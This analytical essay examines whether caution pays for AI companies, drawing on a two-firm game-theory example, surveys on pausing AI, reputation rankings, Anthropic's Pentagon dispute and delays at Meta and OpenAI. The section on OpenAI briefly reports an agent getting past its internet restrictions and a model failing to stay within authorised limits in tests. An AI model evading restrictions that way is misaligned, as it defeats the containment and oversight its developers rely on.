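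A company can be held liable for harm to strangers, but only up to what it can pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company can't lose more than it has, so fear of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

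### One careful company or all of them

Anthropic and Zuckerberg disagree about unilateral caution, in which one company slows down while its rivals do not. Caution can also be coordinated, with all the main companies slowing down by rule or agreement. Polls seldom separate the two. The 2025 Axios and Harris poll asked how companies in general should build AI, and a person who answered "slowly" could still buy from whichever company had the best product.

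Suppose two firms share a market, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both are careful, they earn 50 each. If both are fast, they earn 45 each, because accidents drive some customers away. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast firm earns 60 and the careful one 35.

A firm then earns more by being fast than by being careful, whatever its rival does. It earns 60 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 45 instead of 35 if the rival is fast. Both firms therefore choose speed and earn 45 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

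Some customers might trust the careful firm more and switch to it. The table shows what a firm earns if this moves 0, 6 or 15 from a fast firm to a careful one.

| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Nothing moves | 6 moves | 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast | Careful | 60 | 54 | 45 |
| Careful | Fast | 35 | 41 | 50 |
| Fast | Fast | 45 | 45 | 45 |

If 6 moves, speed still pays, though by less than before. Care becomes the better choice only when more than 10 moves, which is over a sixth of the 60 the fast firm would otherwise earn. The threshold depends on the invented numbers, but a careful company always needs to win enough business to make up for what it loses by being slow.

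Greater trust in AI as a whole is much less useful to a careful firm. Suppose one firm's caution made people more comfortable with AI in general and raised both firms' earnings by 3. The careful firm would earn 38 instead of 35, still less than the 45 it could earn by being fast. Its rival would earn 63 without being careful.

Zuckerberg's point about liability fits the same example. If a fast firm had a one-in-five chance of an accident that cost it 60, accidents would cost it 12 on average. It would then expect to earn 48 against a careful rival and 33 against a fast one, while a careful firm would earn 50 and 35. Caution would be more profitable even if no customer cared about it, as long as the courts made the firm pay for its accidents.

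### Whether a pause would raise trust

The most relevant survey is in Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Just Capital, which promotes responsible business, surveyed 1,000 American adults on 18 August 2026 using Harris's online survey tool. It gives no margin of error because the sample was opt-in.

In that sample, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, half of them strongly. Support was higher, at 78%, among people who used AI every day, and 49% of daily users were strongly in favour. People who used AI a few times a week were just as supportive overall, but less strongly. Those who used it less often were more likely to be unsure, but not to be opposed.

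The question included a reason for the pause and, as Just Capital describes it, no drawback. It also combined a pause with a slowdown, so the 72% includes people who would object to a complete stop. Supporters disagreed about what a pause should achieve. When asked what they most wanted companies to address, 21% said data privacy and security, 20% said safety or the risk of losing control, and 23% named no specific concern.

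Just Capital also asked whether a pause would increase people's trust.

| Group | Would trust AI models more | Would trust AI companies more |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 55% | 51% |
| Daily AI users | 72% | 54% |
| People who oppose a pause | 21% | 31% |

Most of these increases would be small. Only 17% of all adults said their trust in AI models would rise a lot, and 18% said the same of AI companies. Among people who said a pause would make no difference to their trust, 43% said they would still distrust AI, and 23% said they already trusted it.

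Respondents also saw drawbacks to a pause. Forty percent said losing American technological or military dominance would be a major problem, and 35% said the same of the difficulty of getting companies in other countries to cooperate. A third worried about falling behind Chinese models, 30% about job losses at AI companies and among people who build their infrastructure, and 26% about a wider economic downturn.

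Daily users were more likely than the public to call each of these a major problem, even though they were the strongest supporters of a pause. For example, 40% of them worried about a downturn. They may have thought harder about the subject, or simply given stronger answers to every question. The Annenberg survey from earlier that summer found heavy users slightly less likely than other people to want more regulation, so it is too early to say that using AI makes people more cautious.

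Just Capital asked about a pause in AI development generally. People who would trust AI companies more after an industry-wide pause might never notice a delay by one company, and they might not buy from it if they did. The survey therefore supports the idea that coordinated caution would increase trust in the industry as a whole, but it provides little evidence about whether 10 of the fast firm's 60 would move.

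### Whether customers tell the companies apart

People can shift their trust from one company to another only if they see a difference between them. Harris's reputation survey provides some evidence that they do. In its 2026 ranking of the 100 most visible companies in America, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). It was Anthropic's first year on the list (The Washington Times, 2026).

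A company's reputation seems to depend on politics as well as on its behavior. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The party gap also grew for other companies involved in AI, including Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, although it had angered the Trump administration. OpenAI's lower rank may therefore be partly due to Democrats turning against companies they associate with the president, and the published results don't separate this effect from concern about safety.

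Most people may not know enough about AI companies to compare them. In March and April 2026, Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults whether they had strong feelings about any of six companies and recorded their spoken answers. Its report, *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), says that most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Anthropic's high ranking could still be genuine if the people who rated it were mainly those who had heard of it, but it would then reflect the views of a small and unusual group of customers.

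An AI company can also succeed without a good reputation. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September despite its low rank. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Yet young adults use chatbots more than any other age group. Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, which include banks and hospital chains as well as AI companies like OpenAI.

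Some people use AI because they feel they have to. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes a 20-year-old student who thought she needed to learn AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicted with her ethics. Customers like her bring in revenue without trusting the company, and she might choose a more careful company only if its product were just as useful to her.

Business customers matter more to Anthropic than students do, and they seem to care about safety. Just Capital surveyed 105 corporate leaders, 102 institutional investors and 1,000 members of the public in April 2026, and safety and security was the top AI concern of all three groups, well above American competitiveness (*Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives*, 2026). But a company worried about safety may be thinking of its own data. A bank could insist on an AI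 model that never leaks customer records and not care if the maker had tested whether it would help someone build a bioweapon.

Companies don't seem to expect much reward for caution. When Just Capital looked for public information on nine AI issues at 1,002 large American companies, it found none for 498 of them. About 10% had a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm from AI. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, and some may have good policies they haven't published. But a company that expected such a policy to win customers would have good reason to publish it, since customers can't reward a policy they don't know about.

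An experiment with prices would provide much better evidence. Researchers could offer business customers a choice between AI models whose price, ability and amount of independent testing vary at random. If buyers typically paid $22 a month for a tested model when an equally capable untested one cost $20, the testing would be worth a 10% premium to them. The researchers could then make the tested model six months older and see how many buyers still chose it. That would come close to measuring the shift in the two-firm example, especially if buyers spent their own money.

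### When distrust affects the whole industry

Public distrust already seems to hurt AI companies by making data centres harder to build. Local opponents and officials blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to CNBC figures in the Axios article on consumers. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 as communities resisted them. Analysts at Morgan Stanley called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint", and the bank Jefferies told clients the setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors.

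A shortage of data centres weakens the case for speed if a fast company hopes to spend its revenue on computing power. But the shortage also affects careful companies. Anthropic rents its capacity from Amazon, Google and others, so a town that blocks a data centre because residents dislike AI may hurt Anthropic as much as a less careful rival. A company has little reason to slow down to calm the public if its competitors get most of the benefit.

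Slower development also might not calm the opponents, since most of them worry about things like electricity bills rather than AI itself. A company that paid for its own power supply might therefore gain more local support than one that tested its models for an extra three months.

### What has happened to companies that took care

Anthropic has presented itself as the careful AI company since its early years, and a reputation for caution has at least not kept it from finding customers. The Los Angeles Times puts its revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

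Anthropic's growth is weak evidence that caution attracts customers, because the company was keeping up with its rivals as it grew. In February, near the start of the period of growth, it had dropped its pledge to pause. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two business clients provided about a fifth of its revenue, so a few executives' choices could account for much of the growth. Customers may also have chosen Anthropic's models simply for their quality.

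The third quarter suggests that quality mattered a great deal. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in three months, slower than before, and thezvi says the company struggled relative to OpenAI. He blames several unpopular Anthropic models, a dispute over how one of them retained data, and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although others pointed to a seasonal fall in use. If he is right, customers moved their spending within a few months because a rival had a better model, which fits the argument against waiting. A company that fell behind because of caution could lose business in the same way, although caution didn't cause this slowdown.

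#### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a clearer case of a company giving up business on principle. The company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

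OpenAI signed a deal with the department after Anthropic's refusal. With that one customer, as in the two-firm example, the stricter company lost a contract and its rival gained one. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned investors of "significant reputational harm" and of other customers delaying or cancelling purchases. But companies list almost anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that many customers left.

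Slingshot found people across party lines who admired Anthropic's refusal. Several brought up its position without prompting when asked about AI companies. Others praised it just after hearing the interviewer's summary, which described what Anthropic had refused to do but gave no argument from the Pentagon. Neither the praise nor the company's later growth shows how much business Anthropic gained or lost because of the dispute.

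The dispute was also over Anthropic's limits on what one customer could do with models it was already selling, not over how fast it released new ones. Other customers could keep using the existing models. People who admired Anthropic for refusing to help with surveillance might have been less patient if it had held back its next model for six months.

#### Delays at Meta and OpenAI

Meta's delay bears more directly on whether caution hurts a company's business. Zuckerberg says Meta held back Muse, its AI assistant, for several months to work on safety and security, and didn't ask its rivals to wait. After its release in September, Muse topped Apple's App Store. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that OpenAI then announced a competing product and that Wall Street expected Muse to bring in substantial revenue. One technology entrepreneur told her that Meta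 had caught up "like overnight".

So a company can delay a product and still succeed with it. Being first also seems to matter less than the argument against waiting assumes, at least for a rich company that arrives late. Meta planned to spend $145 billion in 2026, mostly on computing, and could advertise Muse to the billions of people who use its other services. A smaller company might not recover from a delay so easily. Only Meta knows how much of the delay was for safety work rather than ordinary engineering, or how many subscriptions it would have sold in those months.

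In August OpenAI said it had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it stopped more training after an agent got past its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The August pause doesn't seem to have done immediate damage, since OpenAI outperformed Anthropic that quarter, according to thezvi. But a pause in training delays future products, and current sales depend on finished models. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and a popular new model could easily hide the damage from a two-week pause.

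Shelving GPT-6.1 was a more expensive kind of caution, because it left OpenAI without a new model it had planned to sell. By late October, thezvi thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI's next releases. This fits the argument against waiting, but Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 about a week before the news about GPT-6.1, so it might have led for a while anyway. OpenAI's sales over the following months would be better evidence, particularly if business customers said why they had stayed or left.

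### Slowing down together

If customers don't reward caution enough, it could hurt a careful company's business unless rivals slow down too. Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its rivals do. It says it will try to follow the stricter safety measures it recommends for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

In the two-firm example, a promise like this removes the reward for speed if both firms make it and keep it. A firm that broke its promise would soon face a fast rival and earn 45, so it would do better to stay careful and earn 50. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm could train a faster model for a year before anyone noticed, it would earn 60 in the meantime.

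Amodei's September proposal included giving outside evaluators extensive access to each company's systems, which would help with this problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would take a similar approach. Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluators, but he rejects a coordinated slowdown and, Forlini reports, did so again in October. She calls this a "weakest link" problem, in which a slowdown works only as well as its least willing member allows.

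That may be a little too pessimistic. If the leading companies slowed down and Meta didn't, Meta would have to catch up with them before it could set a faster pace. Catching up would have taken longer in 2025 than in October 2026, when Meta was already close to the front. Companies in China would present the same difficulty even if every American company agreed to slow down.

A legal requirement would remove the need for Meta's consent, at least within the United States. Anthropic's policy favours third-party oversight of all relevant developers, through national regulation or, in the shorter term, voluntary standards. Respondents to Just Capital's August survey did not agree on who should provide oversight. A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration was the most popular choice, with 23%, followed by a coalition of AI companies, with 18%. Among daily users, 29% chose the coalition.
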